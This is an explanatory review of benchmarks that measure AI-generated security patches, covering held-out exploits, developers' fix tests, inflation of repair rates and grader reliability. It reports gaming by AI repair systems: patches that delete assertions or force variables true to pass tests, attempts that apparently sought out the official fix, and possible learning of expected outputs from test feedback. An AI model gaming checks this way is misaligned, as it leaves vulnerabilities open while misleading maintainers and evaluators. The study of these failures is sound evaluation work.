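VulnRepairBench has two sets of held-out exploits, all written by hand. A fix-closed exploit works on the vulnerable version but fails after the official fix. A residual exploit works on both. The benchmark has 324 fix-closed exploits across its 101 cases and 66 residual exploits across 40 of them, so in about two out of five cases the researchers found an attack that the official fix had missed.

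The official fix would by definition score 100% on the fix-closed exploits and 0% on the residual ones. PatchBench has no equivalent of the residual set, so it gives a patch no credit for blocking attacks that the developers overlooked.

Residual exploits are the less certain of the two kinds of evidence, because no accepted fix confirms that the behavior is a flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore checked each project's later history and could determine what had happened to 23 gaps. Developers had closed 14 of them, half within about two years of the original fix. For 12 of the 14, the change or the issue it resolved describes the same defect, so those gaps were almost certainly real. The other nine were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects. Some of the nine may be harmless in practice, because several of the exploits directly call a library function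 or command-line tool that an attacker may be unable to reach.

### An agent that attacks the patch

P2Patch, the repair system from the same paper, searches for further exploits as part of the repair. One AI agent writes a working exploit, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it succeeds, the patching agent has to block the new exploit too, and the attack starts again, for up to four rounds. A control program runs the exploits and decides the outcome, so neither agent can declare its own success.

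In 41 of 101 runs (41%), the attacking agent found a working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. Only 99 runs reached this attack, so replaying the original exploit had a false discovery rate of 41/99, also 41%, and an inflation factor of 99/58, or 1.7. This inflation factor is close to PatchBench's 1.83, but that may be a coincidence because the bugs and repair systems differ so much.

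The share of faulty patches could be higher than 41%, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a patch is complete. In the Hutool case, the attacking agent found no way to break the patch, but four of the five held-out exploits defeated it.

Iranmanesh and colleagues nonetheless call 41% an upper bound, because they are counting distinct exploits and some of the 68 that the agent found may be the same attack in a different encoding. They told the agent to find a new route, but the control program rejected only repeats of an earlier command. This hardly matters to a maintainer, because if re-encoding an attack gets it past a patch, the vulnerability is still there.

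Revised patches also failed often. The agent broke the revised patches in 15 of the 41 runs in the second round, 8 of those 15 in the third, and 4 of those 8 in the fourth. The failure rate does not fall from round to round, which is not very surprising because only runs with a difficult flaw or a poor patch reach the later rounds.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three other models and found new exploits in 31% to 47% of runs. These rates are poor for comparing models because each model attacked its own patches, so a low rate can come from good patches or from a weak attacker. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate, but its final patches also blocked the most held-out exploits.

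### Coverage and repair rates

To measure how much the attacks helped, Iranmanesh and colleagues compared P2Patch with a single-pass baseline, in which Claude Code writes a patch from the description of the flaw without seeing any exploit. All the versions below used Claude Haiku 4.5. The percentages are coverage, the share of held-out exploits that a patch blocks, averaged over cases.

| Repair method | Fix-closed exploits (101 cases) | Residual exploits (40 cases) |
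|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| One exploit to block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| P2Patch, with up to four rounds of attack | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the rounds of attack, and most of it was on residual exploits. On fix-closed exploits, 81 of the 101 cases scored the same under P2Patch as under the baseline. P2Patch cost $2.09 per case, compared with $0.45 for the baseline.

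The baseline's patches blocked every fix-closed exploit in 65 of the 101 cases (64%), against a coverage of 78.1%. P2Patch did so in 76 cases (75%), against a coverage of 84.7%. Coverage is higher than the share of vulnerabilities repaired because it includes partial repairs. For a vulnerability in Apache Commons Text, for example, both methods blocked four of twelve exploits. This counts as 33% coverage, but an attacker could still use any of the other eight.

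Even 64% may overstate the repair rate, because the exploits cover only the routes their writers thought of, and some cases have just one exploit. The baseline blocked every residual exploit in only 15 of the 40 cases that had any.

A model can also have low coverage because few of its patches were accepted, since a case without an accepted patch scores zero. To be accepted, a patch had to pass regression checks and a review by two people who did not know which model or method had produced it. The reviewers rejected 26 completed patches from GPT-5.6-luna. After these rejections and other failures, the model had accepted patches for only 66 of the 101 cases. Those patches blocked 90.9% of fix-closed exploits on average, but the model's coverage over all 101 cases was 59.4%.

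The researchers selected residual exploits because the official fixes fail on them, so the professional developers' fixes would score zero in the residual column. A cheap model can score higher there, as when the baseline patch for plexus-utils blocked the exploit that the 2016 fix had missed, but the comparison is biased against the developers. On the fix-closed exploits, the selection favors the developers instead.

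### Re-scoring published repair systems

The held-out exploits can also test patches from other systems. Iranmanesh and colleagues reran San2Patch, PatchAgent and LoopRepair, which uses traces of the attacker's data to improve its patches. They ran each system with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the C and C++ cases that its own benchmark shares with VulnRepairBench. The table omits cases they could not measure.

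| System | Shared cases | Cases with a patch | Patches blocking every fix-closed exploit | Average coverage | P2Patch on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San2Patch | 33 | 28 | 17 | 60.8% | 92.2% |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 16 | 12 | 83.6% | 92.9% |
| LoopRepair | 39 | 29 | 10 | 32.5% | 93.0% |

Measured against the fix-closed exploits, the false discovery rates of the systems' own checks are:

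San2Patch: 11/28 = 39%

PatchAgent: 4/16 = 25%

LoopRepair: 19/29 = 66%

LoopRepair had accepted its patches after testing them on a single crashing input, which probably explains part of its high rate. The samples are small and the systems faced different cases, so the figures can't be used to rank them. PatchAgent's true rate could plausibly be below 10% or close to half. Average coverage on residual exploits was between 10% and 18%, based on only 6 to 11 shared cases per system.

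P2Patch's large lead deserves some caution because the same research group built the system and the benchmark. Its agents never saw the held-out exploits, but the group may have tended to write exploits for the kinds of incomplete patch it designed P2Patch to catch. The other systems' failures are firmer evidence, since each failed patch comes with an exploit that still works against it.

### FLAWED: six recent vulnerabilities, 6,080 patches

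The main P2Patch experiments use small models, and many of the vulnerabilities are old. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's research team, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026. Their paper is titled *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, and the acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

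The six vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Each had a serious impact and an official fix that changed several files, functions or code paths. The models worked in three ways: they wrote a patch in one go, revised it with feedback from a validator, or explored the code freely. The researchers combined these with nine prompts per vulnerability and ran each combination 20 times:

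3 × 9 × 20 × 6 vulnerabilities × 2 models = 6,480 attempts

They removed 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080 patches.

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of these patches were clean fixes, which closed every known exploit path and left the program's other behavior intact. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed other behavior, for example by refusing valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. A critical review, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), quotes the paper's figure of 4.5% for patches that added a vulnerability. By subtraction, about 49% left at least one known exploit path open without adding a new flaw.

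If the study had ignored changes in behavior, the success rate would have been at least 46.1%, or 1.77 times the rate of clean fixes. A benchmark that tested patches only against held-out exploits would overstate success in the same way, however good the exploits were.

According to 1Password, more than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile. In the Spring AI case, user input could reach a component that executes expressions as code. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the input, which stopped the known attack, but the component would still run anything that got past the filter. The proper fix replaces the component with a restricted version.

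Excluding them leaves about 17%. This is much more likely to be a share of all patches, since removing a third of the 26.0% gives roughly that number, although Hoodlet describes it as 17% of the clean fixes in eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*.

### How reliable the FLAWED grades are

Language models grade the patches in FLAWED, whereas VulnRepairBench scores patches by running exploits. Each of the two models graded its own patches in a fresh session and also graded the other's, using the official fix as the standard, and the reported results average the two grades. Mierczuk and colleagues had the models review each other's work to balance their biases, and passed disagreements to people. Neither step helps when both models overlook the same error.

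According to flyingpenguin, the automated grade matched the researchers' review for 65.9% of the patches they checked. The grade has five possible outcomes, so some of these disagreements wouldn't affect whether a patch counts as a clean fix, but with a match rate this low, the 26% figure could still be far off.

The known grading errors mostly make the models look better than they were. The graders' standard for the Linux flaw "Copy Fail" was the first official fix, which had an off-by-one error that the maintainers corrected in the next commit. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers later compared code and found the same error in 248 of 783 patches, of which the graders had caught 24. Even if the graders had counted the other 224 as clean fixes, correcting this would lower the clean rate by less than four percentage points. In the Chrome case, about 40% of the patches with the right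 overall design had only moved the flaw elsewhere, and the graders marked many of those as clean too.

The Copy Fail error resembles the one in plexus-utils, except that the maintainers noticed it almost immediately. It also makes the lack of a human comparison more important. FLAWED does not measure how often developers write a clean fix on the first try for vulnerabilities this complex.

### Why 26% is not a general rate

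The researchers chose six vulnerabilities that needed complicated fixes, which ruled out simple cases such as a missing length check in one function. The clean-fix rate also varied widely among the six. Thousands of patches give a precise average for these vulnerabilities under these conditions, but they are weak evidence of how the models would do on other vulnerabilities.

Some prompts deliberately included wrong information about the cause or the right approach, to imitate a mistaken developer or a misleading tool. 1Password reports a clean-fix rate of 31% when the models received only carefully checked guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong. A larger share of misleading prompts would therefore have lowered the overall rate, even with the same models.

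The effect of correct guidance is uncertain. flyingpenguin quotes rates from the paper of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance, while 1Password's figure for correct guidance is 31%. The higher figures probably cover different prompts or come from different versions of the analysis. In both comparisons, wrong guidance reduced the rate by at least half.

1Password acknowledges that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. Trail of Bits goes further and says the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. Trail of Bits has a stake in the dispute because it partners with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in open-source software (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and FLAWED criticises two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects that the paper claims there is very little prior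 work but omits AutoPatchBench, and that its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry.

Because the patches have been released, somebody could write several working exploits for each of the six vulnerabilities, confirm that the corrected official fixes block them, and run them against all 6,080 patches. This would be a better test than the argument here because it would measure open exploit paths rather than rely on model judgments. The changes in behavior would still need separate tests.

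## Running the tests that developers wrote for their fix

An exploit can show that an attack still works, but not what the program should do with the attacker's input once the attack fails. The developers had to decide on this behavior when they fixed the vulnerability, and many projects expect them to record the decision in a new test. A benchmark can take this test from the developers' commit, hide it from the repair system and run it on the system's patch. Yu and colleagues call such tests PoC+ tests, because developers often start from the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) and add the result they expect.

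### From a crashing input to an expected result

The simplest way to write such a test is to run the PoC on the fixed program and record what happens. Yu and colleagues sort PVBench's 20 projects into three groups by what a test can record, which depends on the kind of program.

Eleven projects, with 110 of the 209 vulnerabilities, read a file and produce visible output. Their tests run the program on the PoC and compare the output with a stored copy of the expected output. For a buffer overflow in Exiv2, which reads the data that cameras attach to photos, the expected output includes the file's size, a message that the file contains no such data, and the exit code 253. In libxml2, an XML library, one PoC defines an element as a substitute for itself. The test requires an error message saying that the definition is circular, so a patch would fail if it made libxml2 accept the file without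 an error.

Five of these projects, including PHP and the compiler project LLVM, have scripts that generate the expected output. The scripts save work, but they record everything the fixed program prints, including details that nobody chose deliberately.

Four of the projects are libraries, which account for 27 of the vulnerabilities. Their PoCs are often short programs that call several library functions in order. In one PoC for HDF5, a library for scientific data, the fourth of five calls causes the crash. The developers turned this PoC into a test that checks the result of every call and requires the fourth to return an error code. Yu and colleagues call this intermediate checking. A patch that made the fourth call return an empty result and report success would stop the crash but fail the test.

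The other five projects, which account for the remaining 72 vulnerabilities, run scripts. Most are interpreters for languages such as Python and JavaScript. Their PoCs are scripts too, so the developers can write the checks into them. One PoC crashed Python by calling `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`. The new test requires this call to raise a `TypeError`, Python's usual error for an argument of the wrong type. It also requires a `TypeError` when `None` is replaced with the number 123. The PoC didn't include that second call, so a patch that handles only `None` would fail.

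### Two patches for PHP's range()

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between a start and an end, counting in steps of 1 by default (Banyard, 2023, *Define proper semantics for range() function*). It accepts both numbers and text, so `range(9.9, '0')` should treat the text `'0'` as a number and count down from 9.9. This call crashed the interpreter in one version of PHP.

The function used a number to represent each argument's type: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. If either type was 6 or more, the function added the two types to check whether both arguments were text, in which case it would return a list of characters. A total below 12 meant that at least one argument was a number. But 5 and 7 also add up to 12, so when given a decimal number and an array, the function treated the decimal number as text and read memory it should not have touched.

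Yu and colleagues explain the crash with an array as the second argument, but the PHP 8.3.3 release notes, reposted by Linux Compatible, give the crashing call as `range(9.9, '0')`. The 7 is a little puzzling for that call, because `'0'` is text and should count as 6. The function probably also uses 7 internally to mark single-digit text.

The developers replaced the addition with a direct check of whether either argument's type was below 6, so mixed arguments now go to the part of the function that handles numbers. An AI-generated patch kept the faulty addition and put a check just before the point of the crash. That check stops the function with an error if either argument is not text.

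Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. The developers' new test checks that `range(9.9, '0')` returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 in steps of 1. PHP passes this test with the developers' patch, but with the AI-generated patch it stops with a fatal error on this legitimate call because the first argument is not a string.

Some fix tests are much weaker. One was written for an older crash in `range()`, outside PVBench, that involved very large negative integers and a step of 0.01. The reporter notes in PHP's bug tracker that the proposed patch stops the crash but doesn't give an accurate result. The maintainers' test, kept in Debian's *range_bug71197.phpt*, calls the function twice, ignores the return values and expects no output. A patch that returned an empty list would pass, so this test adds almost nothing to replaying the PoC. The test for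 a closely related crash, in Debian's *range_bug71132.phpt*, counts the elements and expects 514.

### How PVBench uses the tests

Yu and colleagues picked popular projects on GitHub with well-documented vulnerabilities and went through ten years of reports by hand. They kept a vulnerability only if they could reproduce it and the developers had added a test with the fix. They also left out fixes that introduced a new feature, because the new test might then require a feature the vulnerable version was never meant to have.

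PHP, Python, LLVM and Google's JavaScript engine V8 supply 126 of PVBench's 209 vulnerabilities. Their existing suites range from about 19,000 to 129,000 tests, so even the looser check is demanding by ordinary standards. More bad patches may pass in projects with fewer tests, but PVBench can't measure that when the developers added no test with their fix.

The experiment tested three repair systems: PatchAgent, San2Patch and a version of the general coding agent SWE-agent adapted to C and C++. Each system made five attempts at every vulnerability with each of two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, for 6,270 attempts in all.

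The first stage, the PoC and the existing tests, accepted 2,952 patches, or 47.1% of attempts. Of those, 1,702 also passed the fix tests, or 27.1% of attempts. The inflation factor and the false discovery rate are therefore:

2,952 / 1,702 = 1.73

1,250 / 2,952 = 42.3%

The table gives the results for each combination, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts.

| System and model | PoC and existing tests | Fix tests as well | False discovery rate | Inflation factor |
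|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.0% | 40.1% | 1.67 |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% | 1.72 |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.8% | 49.8% | 1.99 |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% | 1.93 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% | 1.48 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 42.0% | 1.72 |

PatchAgent wins under either check, but San2Patch's lead over SWE-agent shrinks under the stricter one. The lead falls from 24 percentage points to 11 with GPT-4.1, and from 12 points to one with Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who used the usual repair rate to choose between San2Patch and SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 would have relied on a difference that comes mostly from patches that fail the stricter check.

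The false discovery rates for PatchAgent and San2Patch are higher than the 25% and 39% that Iranmanesh and colleagues found with held-out exploits. Fix tests also reject patches that block every attack but change the program's behavior, which probably explains part of the difference. The vulnerabilities and models differed too, and the exploit experiment covered only 16 patches from PatchAgent.

### Vulnerabilities where every accepted patch failed

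Each vulnerability received up to 30 patches, five from each of the six combinations. Yu and colleagues counted how many passed each stage. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of vulnerabilities.

| Patches that stopped the PoC and passed existing tests | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| There were none | 14 | 6.7% |
| All of them passed the fix tests | 65 | 31.1% |
| Some passed the fix tests and some failed | 71 | 34.0% |
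| All of them failed the fix tests | 59 | 28.2% |

When all six combinations are pooled and results are counted by vulnerability, the repair rate is 195 out of 209 (93%) under the looser check and 136 out of 209 (65%) under the stricter one. This way of counting lowers the inflation factor from 1.73 to 1.43.

The 59 vulnerabilities in the last row are the most troublesome for a maintainer, because choosing the best of several accepted patches, as Team Atlanta did with a language model, can't help when all of them fail. Yu and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the vulnerability than on the repair system. That seems to describe these results accurately, although some of the 59 may have fix tests that require a result no outsider could have guessed.

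The type of vulnerability also mattered. Patches for null-pointer errors and for overflows on the stack, the memory area that holds a function's local variables, failed the fix tests especially often. The standard remedies are to check for a null pointer or check the length, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the models added these checks without determining why the bad value had arisen. Patches for integer overflows were fairly reliable. The standard remedy there is to use a larger data type, and developers often do the same in their own fixes.

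Reachable assertions were the hardest type to repair. An assertion stops the program when a condition set by the developers is false, so an attacker who can make that condition false can shut the program down. The patches that got through the first stage were more reliable than those for other types. Some of that reliability may be illusory, because Yu and colleagues found patches that simply deleted the assertion and still passed the fix tests.

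### What the rejected patches got wrong

Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' fixes and classified each by its main fault. Their table lists 680 patches (54%) that violated a specification, 515 (41%) that addressed the wrong root cause and 55 (4%) that followed poor coding practice. The paper's text gives slightly different percentages for the first two, but the counts in the table add up to 1,250.

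The AI-generated `range()` patch belongs to the largest group. It edits the right function but rejects arguments that PHP's manual allows. Requirements like this are often easier to find in the documentation than in the code, so Yu and colleagues suggest also giving repair systems the manuals and interface descriptions, though they did not test whether this helps.

A patch counts as addressing the wrong root cause if it edits a different function from the one the developers edited. A patch elsewhere could be just as good, but these patches also failed a test, which makes a misunderstanding of the root cause more likely. In one Python case, the PoC deleted a list of field names that every syntax-tree object is supposed to have, then created such an object. Python crashed later, when a general-purpose function searched the missing list. The AI-generated patch made that function return an error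 when it received nothing to search. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object, because Python's documentation says the list must exist.

San2Patch with Claude Sonnet 4 was the only combination that edited the wrong function more often than it violated a specification, perhaps because San2Patch relies on the sanitizer report. With GPT-4.1, though, San2Patch violated specifications more often.

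The smallest group includes an LLVM patch for an integer overflow. The patch adds two signed numbers and then checks whether the result is larger than the first. In C++, signed overflow is undefined behavior, so the compiler may assume it never happens and remove the check. The developers' fix uses an addition routine that reports overflow. Another patch in this group, for PHP, returns an error as soon as it finds a missing value, although the function already handles that case a few lines later.

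### What the fix tests let through

Yu and colleagues also read all 1,702 patches that passed the fix tests to check how reliable the tests were. They judged 1,266 (74.4%) to be equivalent to the developers' fix. To be equivalent, a patch had to have the same function, the same logic without side effects, and the same growth in time and memory use as inputs get larger.

Another 56 patches (3.3%) worked but were slower or used more memory. In one Python function, if an error occurred while the program was filling in a list, the clean-up code tried to release entries that didn't exist yet. The AI-generated patch cleared every entry in advance, which takes longer for longer lists, whereas the developers recorded how many entries were ready. Yu and colleagues don't regard the slower solution as necessarily worse, and in many projects nobody would notice the difference.

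Another 208 patches (12.2%) were correct, though less obviously. For example, a PHP function that listed a class's properties tried to look up stored values for "virtual" properties, which have none, and read past the end of a table. The developers changed the function to skip virtual properties. The AI-generated patch checked each position against the size of the table before reading it, which works, but the next programmer can't tell from it why a position might be invalid.

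The remaining 172 patches (10.1%) got around a check or hid the error, and Yu and colleagues consider these incorrect even though they passed everything. Some deleted an assertion or changed a variable just beforehand to make it true. Others prevented an overflow by reserving far more memory than the program needed, and a longer input may well overflow that too. Leaving these patches out lowers the repair rate further:

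(1,702 − 172) / 6,270 = 24.4%

By this count, the PoC and the existing tests overstated the repair rate by a factor of 1.93, because 48% of the patches they accepted were wrong. Fix tests removed most of that overstatement without manual review, but about one in ten of the patches they accepted was still wrong.

All the authors classified the patches separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They don't report how often they agreed at first. Deciding whether a patch was correct but obscure or circumvented a check must sometimes have been a matter of opinion, so the 24.4% is less exact than it looks.

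Yu and colleagues treat the share of patches that pass the fix tests as an upper bound on the true repair rate, and the share equivalent to the developers' fix as a lower bound. For PVBench as a whole, the bounds are 27.1% and 20.2%. The upper bound holds only if fix tests never reject a correct patch, which is doubtful.

Like a reference patch, a fix test doesn't exist until somebody has repaired the vulnerability. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for evaluation and leave generating such tests from scratch to later work.

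### A second collection, with Go and Rust

PVBench contains only C and C++ projects, and the models tested on it date from 2025. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) covers 112 bugs from 84 projects, with 25 bugs in C and C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Shi and Xing also worked on PVBench. All ten of the paper's C and C++ projects are in PVBench too, as is the `range()` bug, so most of the new evidence comes from the Go and Rust bugs.

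The grader builds the patched program, runs each PoC ten times, runs the existing tests, then adds the developers' new tests and runs the suite again. Before adding a bug to the benchmark, Le and colleagues checked that the developers' patch passed all four steps. They excluded bugs whose fix came without a meaningful test.

The ten runs protect against unreliable exploits, although a useless patch would still pass all ten 11% of the time if the exploit worked on only a fifth of runs. The script that runs the PoC reports a failure only for a crash linked to the vulnerability.

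The main comparison used the open-source agent OpenCode with three Claude models. The agent received a description of the bug and the commands for building and testing the project, but not the PoC. This avoids the oracle reuse found in SEC-bench, although the descriptions of C and C++ bugs included a sanitizer report.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes existing tests | Passes fix tests | False discovery rate of the PoC check | Inflation factor |
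|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% | 1.49 |

With Opus 4.7, 101 of the 112 patches (about 90%) stopped the PoC and 68 (about 61%) passed the maintainers' fix tests. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* accurately reports these percentages and adds that the model failed the fix tests on roughly four bugs in ten, a figure that includes patches that didn't stop the PoC. Among the patches that did stop it, about one in three failed the tests.

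The looser check here is the PoC alone, whereas PVBench's also includes the existing tests. This difference has little effect, because only six of the Opus 4.7 patches failed an existing test. Even if all six had stopped the PoC, adding the existing tests would lower the false discovery rate only from 33% to 28%.

For Claude Sonnet 4, whose results are broken down by language, the fix tests rejected 14 of the 23 C and C++ patches that had stopped the PoC (61%), 17 of 43 in Go (40%) and 7 of 21 in Rust (33%). With so few patches, the differences could be partly chance. They may also arise because many PoCs for C and C++ are files that merely crash the program, while those for Go and Rust are small programs written for the bug. A PoC written this way can also check the output, which leaves fewer bad patches for the fix tests to reject. For example, one Go library removes dangerous code from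 web pages, and its flaw never causes a crash, so its PoC has to inspect the result.

Across all the paper's experiments, only one of 734 outcomes failed the PoC but passed the fix tests, so replaying the PoC rarely changes the verdict when a grader already has a good fix test. The replay still takes few resources, and it matters when the fix test is as weak as PHP's older one for `range()`.

Le and colleagues argue that a patch which stops the PoC from working but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. This is convincing when the flaw is still there, but too strong for the `range()` patch, which replaced an invalid memory read with an error message. A maintainer might reasonably accept that patch for a few days while looking for a better one.

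### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.7, the number of patches that passed the fix tests rose by 19, from 49 to 68, while the number that stopped the PoC rose by 14, from 87 to 101. The gap between the two rates shrank from 34 percentage points to 29. These numbers don't support Le and colleagues' claim that success on the fix tests improved much more slowly than success on the PoC. The PoC rate had less room to rise, though, and it did improve faster when measured by the remaining failures, because PoC failures fell by 56% and fix-test failures by 30%.

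The gap narrowed only with the last model, Opus. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, it grew slightly, to 37 points, and the false discovery rate barely changed. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so the last model was bigger as well as newer.

Each model had only one attempt per bug, and the last two models each produced about 100 patches that stopped the PoC, so the drop in the false discovery rate from 43% to 33% could still be due to chance. There is better evidence that Opus 4.7 produced more patches that pass the maintainers' tests. It had 14 more than Sonnet 4.5 by that measure, but only six more by PoC replay alone.

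## When hidden tests reject correct patches

A test that developers wrote for their own fix can require more than a safe repair. It may check for an error message or return value that the developers happened to choose, and a repair system without access to the test has no information about that choice. A correct patch that uses a different message or value then fails the test, and the benchmark reports a repair rate that is too low.

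### One error message in libxml2

The libxml2 vulnerability in PVBench, where an XML element is declared as a substitute for itself, shows how a hidden test can reject a correct patch. The test compares the program's output with the expected error text, which the project stores in a separate file. According to Yu and colleagues, the expected error is that the declaration "defines a circular substitution group to element declaration 'e'".

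Suppose a patch makes the program detect the loop, reject the file and print "element 'e' cannot be a substitute for itself". The program no longer crashes, and the user learns what is wrong with the file. The patch still fails the hidden test because its error message is worded differently from the one the test requires.

How unfair this is depends on where the message came from. If libxml2 already printed it for longer loops, in which two elements substitute for each other, a careful programmer would find and reuse it. If the developers wrote it for this fix, nobody else could be expected to guess it.

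Other tests in PVBench accept a wider range of patches. The Python test for `sys.remote_exec` requires a `TypeError` but accepts any message, and the HDF5 test only requires the faulty call to return the library's failure code. One LLVM test checks for a particular multiplication in the compiler's output but uses placeholders for the value names, so a patch that changes the names can still pass. An outsider could work out most of these requirements from the conventions of the language or library.

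Researchers usually validate a hidden test by checking that it fails on the vulnerable version of the program and passes on the fixed one. The libxml2 test meets both conditions easily, because the fixed version prints exactly the message that the test expects. This validation shows that the test accepts one correct fix, but not whether it accepts others.

### PatchEval's original tests and results

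Wei and colleagues used the two-version rule for the security tests in PatchEval. They found public exploits or tests for 442 of its 1,000 CVEs and got 192 of them working. They tried to write exploits from scratch for the other 558 and succeeded for 38. Most of the 230 runnable cases therefore depend on public material, including the maintainers' own tests.

To find functionality tests, the researchers searched each project for existing tests of the feature that the fix affects, starting with tests that are stored next to the patched files or depend on them. A patch counts as successful if it passes both these tests and the security test.

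Ten models and three agents each received the vulnerable function and made one attempt per vulnerability. In another experiment, the systems received the test results and could revise their patches for up to five rounds. The table shows the number of successes out of 230 for six of the 13 systems.

| System | Security test | Security and functionality tests | Both, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
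| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 53 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 52 | 122 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 49 | 129 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 43 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53 | 41 | 65 |
| o3 | 42 | 40 | 113 |

When the three agents had to find the vulnerable function themselves, the best result was 43 repairs, by OpenHands.

In the main experiment, the 13 systems made 2,990 attempts. The security tests accepted 638 patches, and 557 of those also passed the functionality tests, so the inflation factor was only 1.15. The factor is probably this low because some of PatchEval's security tests are the developers' fix tests. Of the 2,433 attempts that failed, 2,352 failed the security tests. If those tests rejected good patches, the published repair rates could be much too low.

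Many of the failures were real, though. SWE-agent tried to repair a path traversal in Hoverfly, a tool that simulates web services, by checking that the requested file was inside the permitted folder. The patch defined a variable called `absFinalPath` but then used `tabsFinalPath`, so the program didn't compile. Even with the name corrected, the check would have had the same gap as the 2016 fix in plexus-utils.

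The large gains from feedback are harder to interpret. The feedback included compiler errors, which a model can often correct easily, and failing security tests, which may have revealed real gaps in a patch. But when a test requires a particular message or return value, its failure report often includes the expected result. Some of o3's 73 additional repairs may therefore have come from learning the expected result from these reports, but the totals don't show how many.

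On average, the systems repaired 32.5% of the vulnerabilities whose official fix changed one to five lines, but only 7.7% of those whose fix changed more than 20. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that complex repairs are difficult, which is surely part of the explanation. Overly specific tests could also have widened the gap, because a longer fix contains more choices that a test might depend on.

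### PatchEval-Verified

In July 2026 the PatchEval team released PatchEval-Verified, with updated test environments for the same 230 vulnerabilities. According to the project's repository page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), some of the original security tests came from the projects' regression tests and were too closely tied to particular patches. The team rewrote these tests to check whether the vulnerability was gone, however the patch removed it. It also strengthened the tests so that fewer bad patches would pass by accident.

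On the new version, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of the 230 vulnerabilities (83.9%). Codex repaired 187 with GPT-5.5 and 181 with GPT-5.4. The OpenCode agent with Qwen3.7 Plus repaired 144 (62.6%), the lowest of the nine published results.

The gap between the 193 and the 43 repairs that the best agent managed in 2025, when it had to find the flaw itself, doesn't show how much the rewriting raised the scores. The 2025 experiments included none of the models or agents in the new table, and newer systems would have done better on the old tests too.

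The simplest way to find out would be to run the patches from 2025 through the new tests. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one of the team's two changes raises the number of accepted patches and the other lowers it. Suppose the new tests accept 30 patches that the old ones rejected, and reject 20 that the old ones accepted. The total rises by only 10, although 50 verdicts changed. The repository page doesn't give the number of rewritten tests or changed verdicts.

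Each test environment includes a patch based on the official fix, but the repository page warns that this patch may fail the strengthened security test. The failure could mean that the test caught a real flaw, since official fixes are sometimes incomplete, as the residual exploits in VulnRepairBench show. But it also removes the usual evidence that a correct patch can pass. For each such case, the team would need another fix that passes the test and that a reviewer has judged correct.

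Wrongly rejected patches matter more as repair systems improve. If ten of the 230 tests wrongly rejected a system's patches, they would account for about 6% of the 177 failures of the best system in 2025, but 27% of the 37 failures of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Only six repairs separate the top two systems, so a few bad tests could decide the order of the leading systems.

### Five faulty tests in a benchmark of 20 vulnerabilities

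Two vulnerability-repair benchmarks are called CVE-Bench. The older one, which Wang, Liu and Xiao presented in *CVE-Bench* at the language-technology conference NAACL in 2025, contains 509 CVEs in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP. The newer one has a documented case of tests that rejected good patches. Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro built it from 20 recent vulnerabilities in 18 Python projects, as he describes in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026).

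Gatti Pinheiro had meant to grade patches with the maintainers' own tests, but many of the fixes came without any, so he had Claude Sonnet write the tests from the security advisory, the vulnerable code and the official fix. He checked that each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. But a model that has read the official fix can easily write a test that depends on that fix's details, and that check won't catch the problem.

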